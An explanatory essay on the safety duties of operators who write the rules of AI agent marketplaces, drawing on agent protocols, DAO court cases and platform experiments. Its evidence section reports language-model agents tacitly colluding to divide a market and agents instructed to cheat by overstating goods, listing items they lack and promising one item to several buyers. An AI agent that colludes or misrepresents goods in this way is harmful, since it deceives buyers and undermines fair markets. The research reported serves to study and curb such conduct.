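# Safety responsibility for operators who write the rules of AI agent platforms

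## Agent platforms, their rules and the parties involved

An agent platform is a marketplace or a system for distributing work in which several AI agents deal with each other under common rules. The agents often belong to different people and firms. The platform's operator writes the rules, which determine who may enter, how buyers find sellers, which messages agents can send, when money moves and what is recorded. Discussions of who should be responsible for harm caused by AI tend to start with the company that trained the model and the person or firm that deployed it. Whether the platform's operator should also have safety duties is a newer and less settled question.

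### Agents and how they meet

An agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, the agent acts and observes the result, and the loop repeats. This depends on ordinary software around the model. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as input, while a "scaffold" supplies tools, memory and other services.

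*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) of four UK regulators, distinguishes agents from chatbots in much the same way. Many chatbots can look up live information, but an agent uses what it finds within a plan of its own and may go on to make a payment.

Two agents form a multi-agent system once one of them can affect what the other does or knows, for example by sending a message in plain English or writing to a shared folder. Agents at different firms increasingly communicate through published standards, the best known of which is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the exchange. An agent's owner publishes a "card" at a fixed web address, a machine-readable file stating who the agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to authenticate. A second agent reads the card and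 sends a message, which normally opens a task. The task passes through states such as submitted, working and completed, and the result is returned as an "artifact". Neither side can see the other's tools, memory, model or plan. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol, covers the link between an agent and its tools and data.

It is hard to tell how much of this happens today. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, hardly any were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Most agents worked in-house, and those facing the public had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after A2A, reports more activity in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), citing live use in finance, supply chains and phones. On Huawei devices, for instance, the built-in assistant hands long jobs to agents inside apps. The foundation has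 an interest in making its standard look popular, but the first open markets do exist. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* describes one from a crypto exchange, where agents hire one another, settle payments and build reputations. It opened to developers after a trial with 50 sellers of AI services.

### A marketplace, from admission to settlement

Interaction rules are the terms and code that govern admission, identity, messages, matching, payment, limits, records and sanctions on a platform. Some are in a contract that people accept when they sign up. Many exist only as code, and these are harder to break because an agent cannot use a command that the software does not have.

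The designs of three experimental markets show where each rule applies. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order from businesses' agents. An agent enters by sending its name and a description of what it offers. It receives a token, a kind of electronic pass, which it must attach to every later action. These are the only admission and identity rules, and the description is never checked. A commercial operator could ask for more at entry, such as proof of identity or a trade licence.

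Next the agent requests the list of actions open to it. Magentic Marketplace has five: search, send a text, send an order proposal, pay, and collect messages. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market with 31 actions, from creating a listing to reporting another user. Whoever runs the server controls this list and can extend it without anyone else's cooperation. In Magentic Marketplace, a new action such as "refund" would appear the next time an agent requested the list.

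Platforms also have rules for matching agents. In Magentic Marketplace, only customers' agents can search, so businesses must wait to be found. In the more realistic version of the experiment, search results come in pages of ten. Someone had to choose that page size and the ranking method. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week trial in which agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees, used a very different rule. The software picked agents at random, and an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal only when its turn came, so faster agents had no advantage.

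Message rules determine the form bargaining takes. An order proposal in Magentic Marketplace has fixed fields for items and prices, which a program can check. In BazaarBench, ten of the action types accept free text, which the platform stores without interpreting, so a seller's agent can write almost anything about the goods.

Operators can set limits that apply when agents are about to commit to a deal. Accepting an offer in BazaarBench does not reserve the item, so a seller's agent can promise one phone to two buyers. Wang and colleagues designed it this way to copy markets where people arrange sales by message. A line of code reserving the item would prevent an agent from promising it twice. In Project Deal, no agent went back to its owner for approval once trading had begun, though Anthropic adds that it does not think agents should operate this way in the real world. An operator could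 require a human signature for deals above a certain sum, cap the number of deals per hour, or install a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or slows activity when it crosses a set threshold.

The last stage of a deal is payment and settlement. In Magentic Marketplace, the buyer's agent sends a payment that names the proposal it accepts, and a central transaction layer handles the money. Outside the laboratory, there is also the problem of showing that the agent's owner wanted the purchase. Google's payment protocol for agents addresses this with cryptographically signed "mandates", as Bansal and colleagues note. BazaarBench counts a sale as complete when both buyer and seller have confirmed it. The buyer can inspect goods at a meeting but not goods sent by post, and Wang and colleagues stress that a completed sale in the records does not establish that the buyer received what the seller promised.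 In Project Deal, people brought their items to the office to complete 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

From the first call, the BazaarBench log records every action with its author, time, inputs and result, including actions that the software blocked. Agents can rate and report each other, but the operator again decides what a bad rating or a report leads to. Reid and colleagues point out that reputation only works where identity lasts. Otherwise, an agent with a bad record can come back under a new name.

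### Orchestration systems

An orchestration system is software that splits a task, assigns the parts to agents and passes results between them. The DRCF gives the example of a travel system in which a supervisor agent waits for the accommodation-booking agents to succeed before it passes anything to the flight-booking agents. Orchestration systems have the same kinds of rules as other agent platforms, but in different forms.

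Admission means getting onto the list of agents that may receive work. For matching, a routing agent reads the skills listed on each agent's card and picks an agent, which is why Ghumare thinks the examples on a card are closer to product copy than to documentation. Message rules set how much of the original request is passed along with each part of the job. In the tightly restricted systems that Reid and colleagues looked at, the whole request was passed along, which left little room for misunderstanding. Limits are permissions that set which data an agent may read and which actions it may take. Under A2A, a task can also stop and wait for missing information or authorisation. In settlement, the system accepts the result, combines it with the others and logs the chain of hand-offs, usually without any payment.

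In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) describe a larger system in which a person delegates to an orchestrator, the orchestrator delegates to teams of agents, and the platform adds supporting agents for safety, security and compliance. A single firm often owns the whole system. In an example from the DRCF, the insurer Allianz has seven agents work together on one claim for spoiled food. But once other firms' agents can join, whoever configures the orchestrator sets terms for them, much as a marketplace does.

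### Who can see what, and who can change it

Four parties matter in what follows.

| Party | Role | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model on which an agent runs | Training and test results; calls to the model, if it hosts the model itself | The model's general behaviour, on every platform at once |
| Participant | Owns or uses an agent that acts on the platform | Its own agent's instructions and logs, and the messages that reach it | Its agent's instructions, tools and budget; whether to take part |
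| Platform operator | Sets and can enforce the interaction rules | Traffic between all agents on the platform | The rules, and who has access |
| Protocol steward | Maintains a technical standard for agent communication but runs no platform | None of the traffic | Later versions of the standard |

Participants have the least information where they need it most, about the other firms' agents they deal with. A firm cannot inspect the design, settings or current state of another firm's agent, and each firm's logs stay within that firm. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity". A deal between firms is also hard to undo, because the firm that wants out needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court.

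An operator can see the messages between the parties' agents and the order in which they were sent. It normally cannot see the private instructions behind those messages, and it has no direct view of the goods. Wang and colleagues could compare sellers' claims with the truth because they had stocked the simulated market themselves and kept a separate inventory. A real operator would have to check claims by demanding documents or consulting a public register.

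Protocol stewards are less directly involved. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) was formed in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. It took on the Model Context Protocol at the start and A2A on 17 August 2026. The first stable version of A2A introduced signed cards, which let an agent verify who issued the card it is reading. The signature is not evidence that the advertised skill exists. A steward could add a field for a trade licence to the standard, but could not make any marketplace require it.

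One organisation may hold several of these roles. In Project Deal, Anthropic trained the models, set the market's rules and, in two of the four parallel runs, assigned some participants a weaker model without telling them. In other cases, people dispute who the operator is. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split among those who supply models, supply systems or deploy them. It does not list market operators separately.

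### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any part of the system. Trust rests on knowing where each agent came from. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents inside a shared framework that mediates trust between them. Open environments have no central authority, so an agent has to verify what it can about an unfamiliar agent and distrust the rest, unless enough participants voluntarily adopt common standards.

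The middle tier, the federated one, is the tier with a distinct operator. In a singular system, the same organisation is both operator and participant, so there is no other party to share responsibility. An open environment may have no one to hold responsible for the rules. In a federated system, the participants can agree the framework among themselves or a single mediating party can set it, and the participants' interests can coincide or conflict. In this scheme, a marketplace has one mediating party and participants with conflicting interests. Some marketplaces already have automated traders. For example, Tesla's bidding software sells power from the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, although that software is not a language model.

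The shared framework has two layers. The agreement layer holds what participants commit to by contract: standards of conduct, dispute handling, periods in which either side may cancel, and common definitions. The definitions are needed because a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to the sender and the receiver. The infrastructure layer holds what the software enforces, such as message formats, reputation scores, quotas and circuit breakers. Reid and colleagues identify who can use each of these controls but make no policy recommendations. Being able to use a control does not by itself create a legal duty to use it.

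### Regulation, liability and the repair marketplace

The law can impose a safety duty through regulation or liability. Regulation sets duties that apply before any harm occurs, and a public authority enforces them. For example, if the law requires a licence to work on gas pipes, the authority can act against someone who works without one, even if nobody gets hurt. Liability is an obligation to compensate for harm after it has occurred, and a victim usually has to bring a claim to enforce it. The DRCF's members agree that the regulation they already enforce applies to AI agents.

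Gabison and Xian describe several forms of liability in US law. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect, however careful it was. Under negligence, a party is liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, including care in choosing and supervising those who do the work. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its workers commit on the job, but not normally for those of independent contractors. A claim of any kind is worth little if the defendant is "judgment-proof", meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court would award or is out of the court's reach.

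In an invented example, buyers' agents hire contractors' agents on a repair marketplace. A buyer needs gas work, and the buyer's agent posts the job with a price limit and a date. The operator's rule awards the job to the first bid that arrives within two seconds and meets those terms. Nobody checks for a licence. An unlicensed contractor's agent submits the first qualifying bid and wins the job, and the contractor's faulty work injures someone.

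The case is plausible. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for physical work, opened in February 2026 (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Bansal and colleagues included contractors among their simulated businesses, and customers could ask for qualities such as a "background checked crew".

The injury in the repair case could have happened without any agent malfunctioning. The model developer may have trained a good model, and the buyer's agent may have followed its instructions. The contractor did the dangerous work and is the obvious person to blame. But the operator decided that speed would determine the winner, set a bidding window too short for anyone to review the bids, and could have asked for a licence number at registration. Should the operator have had a duty to prevent the injury, or have to pay some of the compensation, even though it neither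 trained the model nor did the repair?

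## Who counts as the operator

The repair marketplace has an obvious operator, because one company chose the two-second rule, could remove a contractor's agent, held every bid on its servers and presumably took a commission. On other platforms these roles are split among different parties, so a definition of "operator" has to specify which roles matter.

### Four tests

The first test is who wrote the rules, which includes adopting rules that someone else programmed. A company that buys marketplace software and leaves on a setting that gives each job to the fastest bidder has chosen that rule for its market. This test depends on who decides that a rule applies on the platform and who could replace it.

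The second test is who can enforce the rules or exclude an agent that breaks them. Enforcement might mean rejecting a message, holding back a payment or cancelling an agent's access. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain why this power is so strong online. Agents reach other firms' systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of requests that a server accepts. People manage human agents with incentives and penalties, but whoever runs a server can refuse a type of request. Desai and Riedl think this can restrain AI agents more effectively than legal discipline restrains people. The operator's control is still narrower than an owner's, because the operator limits what an agent can do on the platform but does not choose the agent's goals.

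An operator must be able both to set a marketplace's rules and to enforce them. A safety duty would require operators to write better rules or apply the ones they have, so there is no point in imposing it on someone who can do neither. A security contractor who removes agents on a marketplace's instructions can enforce rules but not set them. Someone who writes a code of conduct that no marketplace has to follow has no way to enforce it. Below, "control" means having both powers.

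The other two tests, who can see the interactions and who profits, can strengthen the case that a company is the operator but can't settle it. A company that can read the traffic has a better chance of noticing that the same contractor keeps winning gas jobs without a licence. But if visibility were necessary, an operator could escape its duties by deleting its logs. A fee gives the operator a reason to tolerate harmful trade, and usually some money to pay compensation. But people can also get hurt through a marketplace that charges no fee, and investors and large sellers can profit from a market without having any say in its rules.

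Applying the tests to one rule at a time also helps. A marketplace may control admission while an outside payment firm decides when money moves. The marketplace is then the operator for admission, but it makes little sense to blame it for a payment rule it could not change.

### Hard examples

| Party | Sets the rules | Can enforce or exclude | Sees the interactions | Profits | Operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
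| Firm running only its own agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it is also the only participant |
| Framework vendor with changeable defaults | Drafts them; customers decide | No | Usually not | From licences or support | No |
| Stewards of the Model Context Protocol and A2A | Draft technical standards | No | No | Not from individual deals | No |
| Passive host | No | Only by shutting everything down | Usually not | From rent | No |
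| Platform with rules it cannot enforce | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Not for those rules |
| Orchestrating agent that writes rules at runtime | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No; look for whoever can override it |

Calling a firm the operator of its own agents matters little until another firm's agent joins them. If an insurer's internal claims pipeline wrongly refuses a claim, the customer complains to the insurer whether or not it is called the operator.

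A framework vendor is not an operator, because each customer can change the matching rule without asking and the vendor cannot remove a bad contractor from any customer's market. The case for including vendors is still better than the table suggests. If a hundred marketplaces install the same framework and leave speed-based matching switched on, one change by the vendor could prevent more accidents than a change by any single marketplace. That is a good reason to expect care from the vendor as the maker of a product. The vendor would also count as an operator if the licence stopped customers from changing the matching rule, or if the vendor hosted the software and could suspend agents itself. One market could then have two operators, each responsible for the rules it controls.

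Protocol stewards are more clearly not operators. In its guidance on the EU AI Act, the Agentic AI Foundation places the duties on companies that build or use agents, and warns them that following an open specification does not automatically prove legal compliance. This view benefits the foundation, but it also fits how little a steward can enforce. A steward would come closer to being an operator if it kept a register of approved agents and marketplaces rejected any agent it removed. A company that helps write a standard is still the operator of any marketplace it runs.

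A hosting company that rents out servers can switch off a whole marketplace, but it cannot reject one bid or add a licence check. Platform law has a separate exemption for hosts, with its own conditions. Under the tests here, a host becomes an operator when it starts doing things like vetting sellers or choosing which sellers appear first.

A platform may be unable to enforce its published rules because it does not control the activity, or because it has not built the tools to enforce them. Suppose a repair site bans unlicensed contractors but is only a directory, where agents look up an address and then negotiate elsewhere. The site controls only its listings. Now suppose another site with the same ban runs every negotiation on its own servers but has never built a licence check. Its managers may also say they cannot enforce the ban, but only because they have not paid for the means to do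 it. If the law accepted that excuse, companies would have a reason to leave out safety tools. A better test is what a party could do by changing its own system at reasonable cost. A platform that advertises licensed contractors without checking their licences may also face a claim for misleading its customers, whether or not it is the operator.

The last row is the most difficult. Suppose a householder asks an orchestrating agent to get a kitchen renovated. The agent splits the work into plumbing, gas and tiling, invites bids from contractors' agents and sets the terms itself. Bids are due within two seconds, the lowest wins, and late agents are excluded. No person wrote those rules. The agent cannot pay damages itself, and under the Agentic AI Foundation's guidance, an agent's autonomy does not move responsibility from the company to the agent. The next question is who could have overridden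 it. The householder could have cancelled the job but may never have seen the terms. If a firm hosts the orchestrator, it is the better candidate, because it can build in a rule for all its customers that gas work always needs a licence. But if the householder runs open-source software at home, there is no such firm, and it seems harsh to treat a person who wanted a new kitchen as a platform operator. No court or regulator appears to have settled the point.

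Blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party maintains, make it harder to identify the operator. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) notes that agents could help govern systems built on blockchains, and that nobody can reverse a mistaken transaction once it is recorded.

### Ooki and Lido: who is behind the software?

US courts have already had to ask who operates cryptocurrency platforms that run on code and votes. The code consists of "smart contracts", programs on a blockchain that run automatically when their conditions are met. The voters are members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) and typically vote with tokens that they can buy and sell.

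Ooki DAO began as an ordinary company, bZeroX LLC. From 2019 it ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. It held "administrator keys" that it could use to update the code, pause trading and direct the funds. In August 2021 it handed control to the DAO. Trading continued as before, and the fees went into the DAO's treasury. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, alleged that the founders had transferred control to escape regulation. It sued the DAO for offering trades outside a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check customers' identities.

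Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the CFTC in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). The statute applies to any "person", which includes an association, and Orrick found that the DAO was one. Industry groups argued that token holders did not operate the exchange merely by voting. Orrick disagreed because the token holders controlled the keys, and therefore the software. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, stop its violations and shut down its website. According to a CFTC statement (2023), the order also applied to third parties that provided web hosting or domain names. The court could therefore make a host shut down the site without making it pay the penalty.

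Nobody appeared for the DAO, so Orrick took the CFTC's allegations as true and entered a default judgment. Legal experts in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* thought such a judgment would carry limited weight as precedent.

The Lido case was about who can be held liable for a DAO. Lido's software pools cryptocurrency for "staking", in which owners lock up coins to help run a blockchain and earn rewards. Duane Morris' *The DAO Liability* (2024) explains that holders of Lido's token, LDO, vote in proportion to their holdings, and that Lido would earn about $50 million a year in fees on the complaint's figures. Andrew Samuels bought LDO in 2023, lost money, and sued the DAO and four investment firms, alleging that LDO was an unregistered security. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), one defence was that Lido is just software and so can't be sued.

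In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Chhabria (2024) rejected that defence. On the facts alleged, the DAO was a general partnership. People can form one under California law without meaning to, and its partners can be personally liable for its debts. Three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were plausibly partners because they had taken part in governance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports that the claim against Robot Ventures, another investor, failed because the complaint did not allege that it had taken part, so investing alone was not enough to make a firm a partner.

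The ruling alarmed the industry. ForkLog quotes Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, as warning that even a forum post might now make someone liable. Jennings's firm was a defendant, and the three firms' alleged role went well beyond forum posts, but nobody knows how little participation would be enough. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* (2024) raises the related worry that somebody who buys tokens later could take on potentially limitless liability for earlier events. It suggests setting the DAO up as a proper legal entity to avoid this. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, so Samuels still had to prove the allegations. No appeal decision appears to have followed.

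### Uniswap: rules that nobody could change

*Risley v. Uniswap* is closer to the repair case, because the plaintiffs had lost money to other users of the platform. Uniswap Labs and its chief executive, Hayden Adams, developed the Uniswap Protocol, a set of smart contracts that lets anyone create a pool of two tokens for others to trade against. The price follows the formula x × y = k, where x and y are the quantities of the two tokens and k stays constant during a trade. Leaving fees aside, a pool of 10 ether (a common cryptocurrency) and 1,000 new tokens has k = 10,000. If a buyer adds 10 ether, the pool holds 20, so it must keep 500 tokens and the buyer gets the other 500. Nobody at Labs approves the trade or checks who created the token. In a "rug pull", the creator waits for buyers' ether to build up, then withdraws it and leaves the buyers with worthless tokens.

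The buyers could not identify the creators, so in 2022 they sued Labs, Adams and several investors. To show that Labs had control, they pointed out that it had removed some tokens from its website. But Failla (2023) explained in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* that the website and the Protocol are separate. Labs could hide a token on its website, but people could still trade it by other routes, because Labs had built the contracts so that nobody could change them. Failla dismissed the federal securities claims, writing that it "defies logic" to hold someone who writes code liable for a third party's misuse of the platform.

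The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that dismissal in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), an order without precedential effect. The judges considered the developers' role incidental to the token sales. Because they found no underlying violation, they did not decide whether Adams and the investors were liable for controlling the platform. They sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who dismissed those too in March 2026.

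A defendant is liable in New York for aiding a fraud only if it had actual knowledge of the fraud and gave it substantial assistance. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims Against Creators* reports that the plaintiffs showed neither. General warnings about scam tokens did not prove that Labs knew about these particular ones, and creating a place where fraud could happen did not amount to assisting it. A claim that Labs had unfairly profited failed because the plaintiffs did not allege that it had collected any fees in the relevant period. The software had a switch that would have diverted 0.05% of each trade to the Protocol, but nobody had turned it on. Visibility and profit can therefore affect whether an operator is liable, even though they may not be needed to identify one.

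### How well control explains the cases

The outcomes fit a control test fairly well, since the Ooki DAO lost after its voters held the keys, while Uniswap Labs won because it could not change the Protocol's contracts. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), a law firm's commentary that welcomes the Uniswap result, warns that projects with administrator keys, selected listings or transaction fees may not get the same protection. In March 2026, Congress was considering a bill with a similar distinction, which would protect "non-controlling" blockchain developers from registration requirements.

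The courts' reasoning fits less well. Both courts in the Uniswap litigation compared Labs to Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, which nobody would hold liable for every fraudulent stock purchase. But those exchanges choose which shares to list and can suspend trading. If they are not liable either, lack of control cannot be the whole reason that Labs won. The appeals court also wrote that Labs "operates the Protocol". Part of the explanation is that the claims against Ooki and Lido concerned what the DAOs had done themselves, whereas the Uniswap plaintiffs wanted Labs to pay for frauds committed by strangers. Control can therefore identify the operator without settling whether the operator is liable for what its users do.

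Failla also likened the case to suing Venmo or Zelle, two payment services, over a drug deal paid for through the app, but a later ruling weakens that comparison. In July 2026 a New York judge allowed most of a state fraud case against Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, to go ahead. The company argued that it only runs a payment network and is not responsible for criminals who use it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026), the judge answered that the complaint described misconduct by the company itself, in how it designed, ran, monitored and marketed Zelle. The state still has to prove this, but its theory looks much like a control test, since the state blames the operator for leaving out safeguards that it allegedly could have added.

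Partnership law causes a different mismatch. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the CFTC's position that anyone who votes has joined the group that governs the software. Yet a small token holder cannot change any rule alone. The simplest answer is to treat the DAO as the operator and let partnership or company law decide which members pay its debts.

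These cases reward a company for giving up control completely, which is troubling. Ooki was held liable even after the keys moved from a company to a group of voters, while Labs avoided liability partly because nobody could change the contracts. Failla thought that Labs had probably separated its website from the Protocol on purpose, but was wary of penalising a company for designing a platform that falls outside the securities laws. The protection gained by giving up control has limits, at least in criminal law. Croke Fairchild points to the August 2025 conviction of Roman Storm, a developer of the Tornado Cash software, for conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

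For safety, though, a market that nobody can fix may be worse than one with a careless operator. If the owners of the repair marketplace put the two-second rule into unchangeable code and gave up control, nobody could add a licence check. One solution is to apply the control test at launch as well, when the owners could still have chosen a different rule. They would then be responsible for the design they locked in, but not for failing to act on later warnings. The courts in these cases did not go that far. Such a rule would have to exempt programmers who publish code that somebody else launches, or it would face Croke Fairchild's objection that making infrastructure providers liable for anonymous users would be catastrophic for open-source software.

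## Evidence that platform rules change how safely agents behave

A safety duty on operators would achieve little if agents behaved the same way under any set of rules. Researchers can test this directly by keeping the models fixed, changing a rule and measuring the harm. Few have done so with AI agents, and the harms they measured were mostly high prices, broken promises and wasted money, not injuries like the one in the repair case. Their results suggest that rules matter, sometimes a great deal. A badly chosen rule can also increase harm, and the choice of model can matter just as much as the rules.

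### A written ban and an enforced one

The cleanest test is about collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) copied a 2024 experiment and put language models in charge of two firms that made the same two products. The firms competed in what economists call a Cournot market. In each round, they decided how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival could. The firms could not communicate, but both could see past prices and quantities. They could do well by quietly dividing the market, so that each sold nearly all of one product and behaved almost like a monopolist.

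The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt included a written ban on colluding and dividing the market. The third added enforcement by a program that checked public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. The program first warned a flagged firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort suspended it for a few rounds. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits against their fines. The rules were public, and both firms received a notice of their status every round.

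With fines in place, a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected size of that penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. For example, if collusion brings in an extra $1,000 and the chance of a penalty is one in two, the penalty has to be at least $2,000. Under a written ban with no penalties, S is zero, so the ban gives such a firm no financial reason to avoid colluding.

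To measure collusion, the team compared each run with the result that two competing firms should reach in theory. They looked at how far each firm specialised in one product and how concentrated each product's sales were, measured as the sum of the squared market shares. This sum is 0.5 if two firms split a product's sales equally and about 0.89 if one sells 80 units and the other sells 5. The two measures together gave a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

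| Regime | Mean score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced public rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban barely changed the average score, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models, but the program had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

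The size of the drop calls for some caution. The program penalised firms for high concentration and specialisation, and the study used the same measures for scoring, so firms could have improved their scores by avoiding whatever triggered a fine, without giving customers a better deal. Total profits fell by about 16%, but the fines themselves probably account for some of that. The notices may also have had an effect separate from the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own proposal, and they chose the level of the fines after trial runs, although the reported results come from fresh runs.

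This kind of enforcement requires someone who can see both firms' sales and take money from either firm, and on an agent platform that is the operator.

### Choosing which sellers buyers see

Economists studied platform rules for pricing software before language models began setting prices. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) simulated sellers whose pricing programs used Q-learning to learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. Without intervention, the programs typically set prices above the competitive level. The platform could respond by showing buyers only the cheapest offers.

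In theory, if the sellers are competing, this rule makes them cut their prices to cost in order to be seen. Buyers then gain as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the sellers, so with ten sellers it could hide six. But if the sellers are colluding, hiding some of them leaves buyers worse off, because prices don't fall enough to make up for the lost choice. Both outcomes occurred in the simulations. When buyers gained, the value they got beyond what they paid sometimes rose by more than 35%.

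A second rule also took past prices into account. A seller that cut its price kept its extra visibility in later rounds, as long as it did not raise the price again and no rival undercut it by more than a set margin. This made it harder for colluding sellers to punish one that cut its price. Buyers' gains under this rule sometimes exceeded 75%. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) kept the main conclusion in the published version, that a platform can help buyers but may need rules that respond to past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. An operator that picks the simpler rule without knowing whether its sellers collude could hurt its customers.

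In a more recent study of sellers' pricing tools, *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people build pricing programs on a dashboard and use them to compete. The researchers added features common in commercial tools: warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these changes raised prices, because people set higher starting prices and designed more cooperative programs. A marketplace operator has much less say over the design of such a dashboard if an outside firm supplies it than if the operator does.

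The number of search results a platform shows also affects how well agents buy for their customers. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues varied how many businesses a search returned to a customer's agent. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers, meaning the value of what they received minus what they paid, even though agents could ignore the extra results. The loss was 4% for agents running on GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived early.

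### The advantage of answering first

The agents in Magentic Marketplace chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues found that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than that of any other competitive factor they measured. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 when it was hiring contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

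This complicates the repair case, in which the operator gave the gas job to the first bid that met the buyer's terms. If the operator dropped that rule and let the buyer's agent choose, the agent would probably still take the first offer, so the unlicensed contractor could still win by being quick. To change the result, the operator would have to check licences before anyone could bid, or hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together.

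Bansal and colleagues measured the bias but tested neither remedy, so it is only a reasonable guess that delivering offers together would help. Some agents might instead favour a particular position in the batch. When a search returned three identical businesses, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third one up to two-thirds of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little or no preference for any position.

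### Warnings that buyers never saw

BazaarBench has the most detailed records of unsafe trading by agents, but it was not designed to compare platform rules. Wang and colleagues counted six kinds of failure:

- overstating the condition of an item
- listing an item that the seller does not have
- promising one item to several buyers
- trying to confirm a deal too early
- exposing personal information or trying to move a deal off the platform
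- making reputation claims that the platform's records do not support

The experiment began with three markets of 100 agents that ran for 30 simulated days. One of five models then controlled 20 of those agents for another week. The 20 agents got ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or orders to cheat other traders. The platform's checks were the same in all three conditions.

Even so, the records give some idea of what better rules could have done. During the first month, the software compared the title of each new listing with the seller's inventory and blocked mismatches, but 292 of the 318 attempts to list something the seller did not have still reached the market. In the extra week, the software also checked inventory when buyers inspected goods. It saved 2,319 warnings but showed none to the buyers. Among deals that involved one of the 20 agents, 881 had such a warning,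 and 843 of those went through.

Buyers' agents reacted very differently to problems they could see. In the runs with orders to cheat, 38 deals had an inspection result worse than the condition stated in the listing, and the buyers' agents cancelled 31 of them. The two groups of deals are not strictly comparable, because a missing item is a different problem from a worn one and the deals were not randomly assigned. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the hidden warnings would have stopped a sale if the agents had seen them.

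Wang and colleagues also estimated how reliable inspection would affect the profits from cheating. According to the platform's records, orders to cheat raised an agent's average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. If every inspection had revealed any missing or overstated items and buyers had refused them, agents would have earned about $18 with or without those orders. Real inspections would miss some problems, so this is an upper estimate of what the platform could achieve by fixing its inspection tool.

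Giving agents more information does not always improve results, though. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) set up a market in which 25 agents, spread evenly across five models, hired each other for jobs such as coding and data analysis. Each market ran for 24 rounds, and the researchers repeated each version ten times. With the market, the average completed task was worth 1.58 times as much, after computing costs, as when agents did their own work. But when the researchers told agents which family of models their trading partners belonged to, trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved. When the researchers instead had the market replace its poorest agents six times as fast, both quality and wealth fell.

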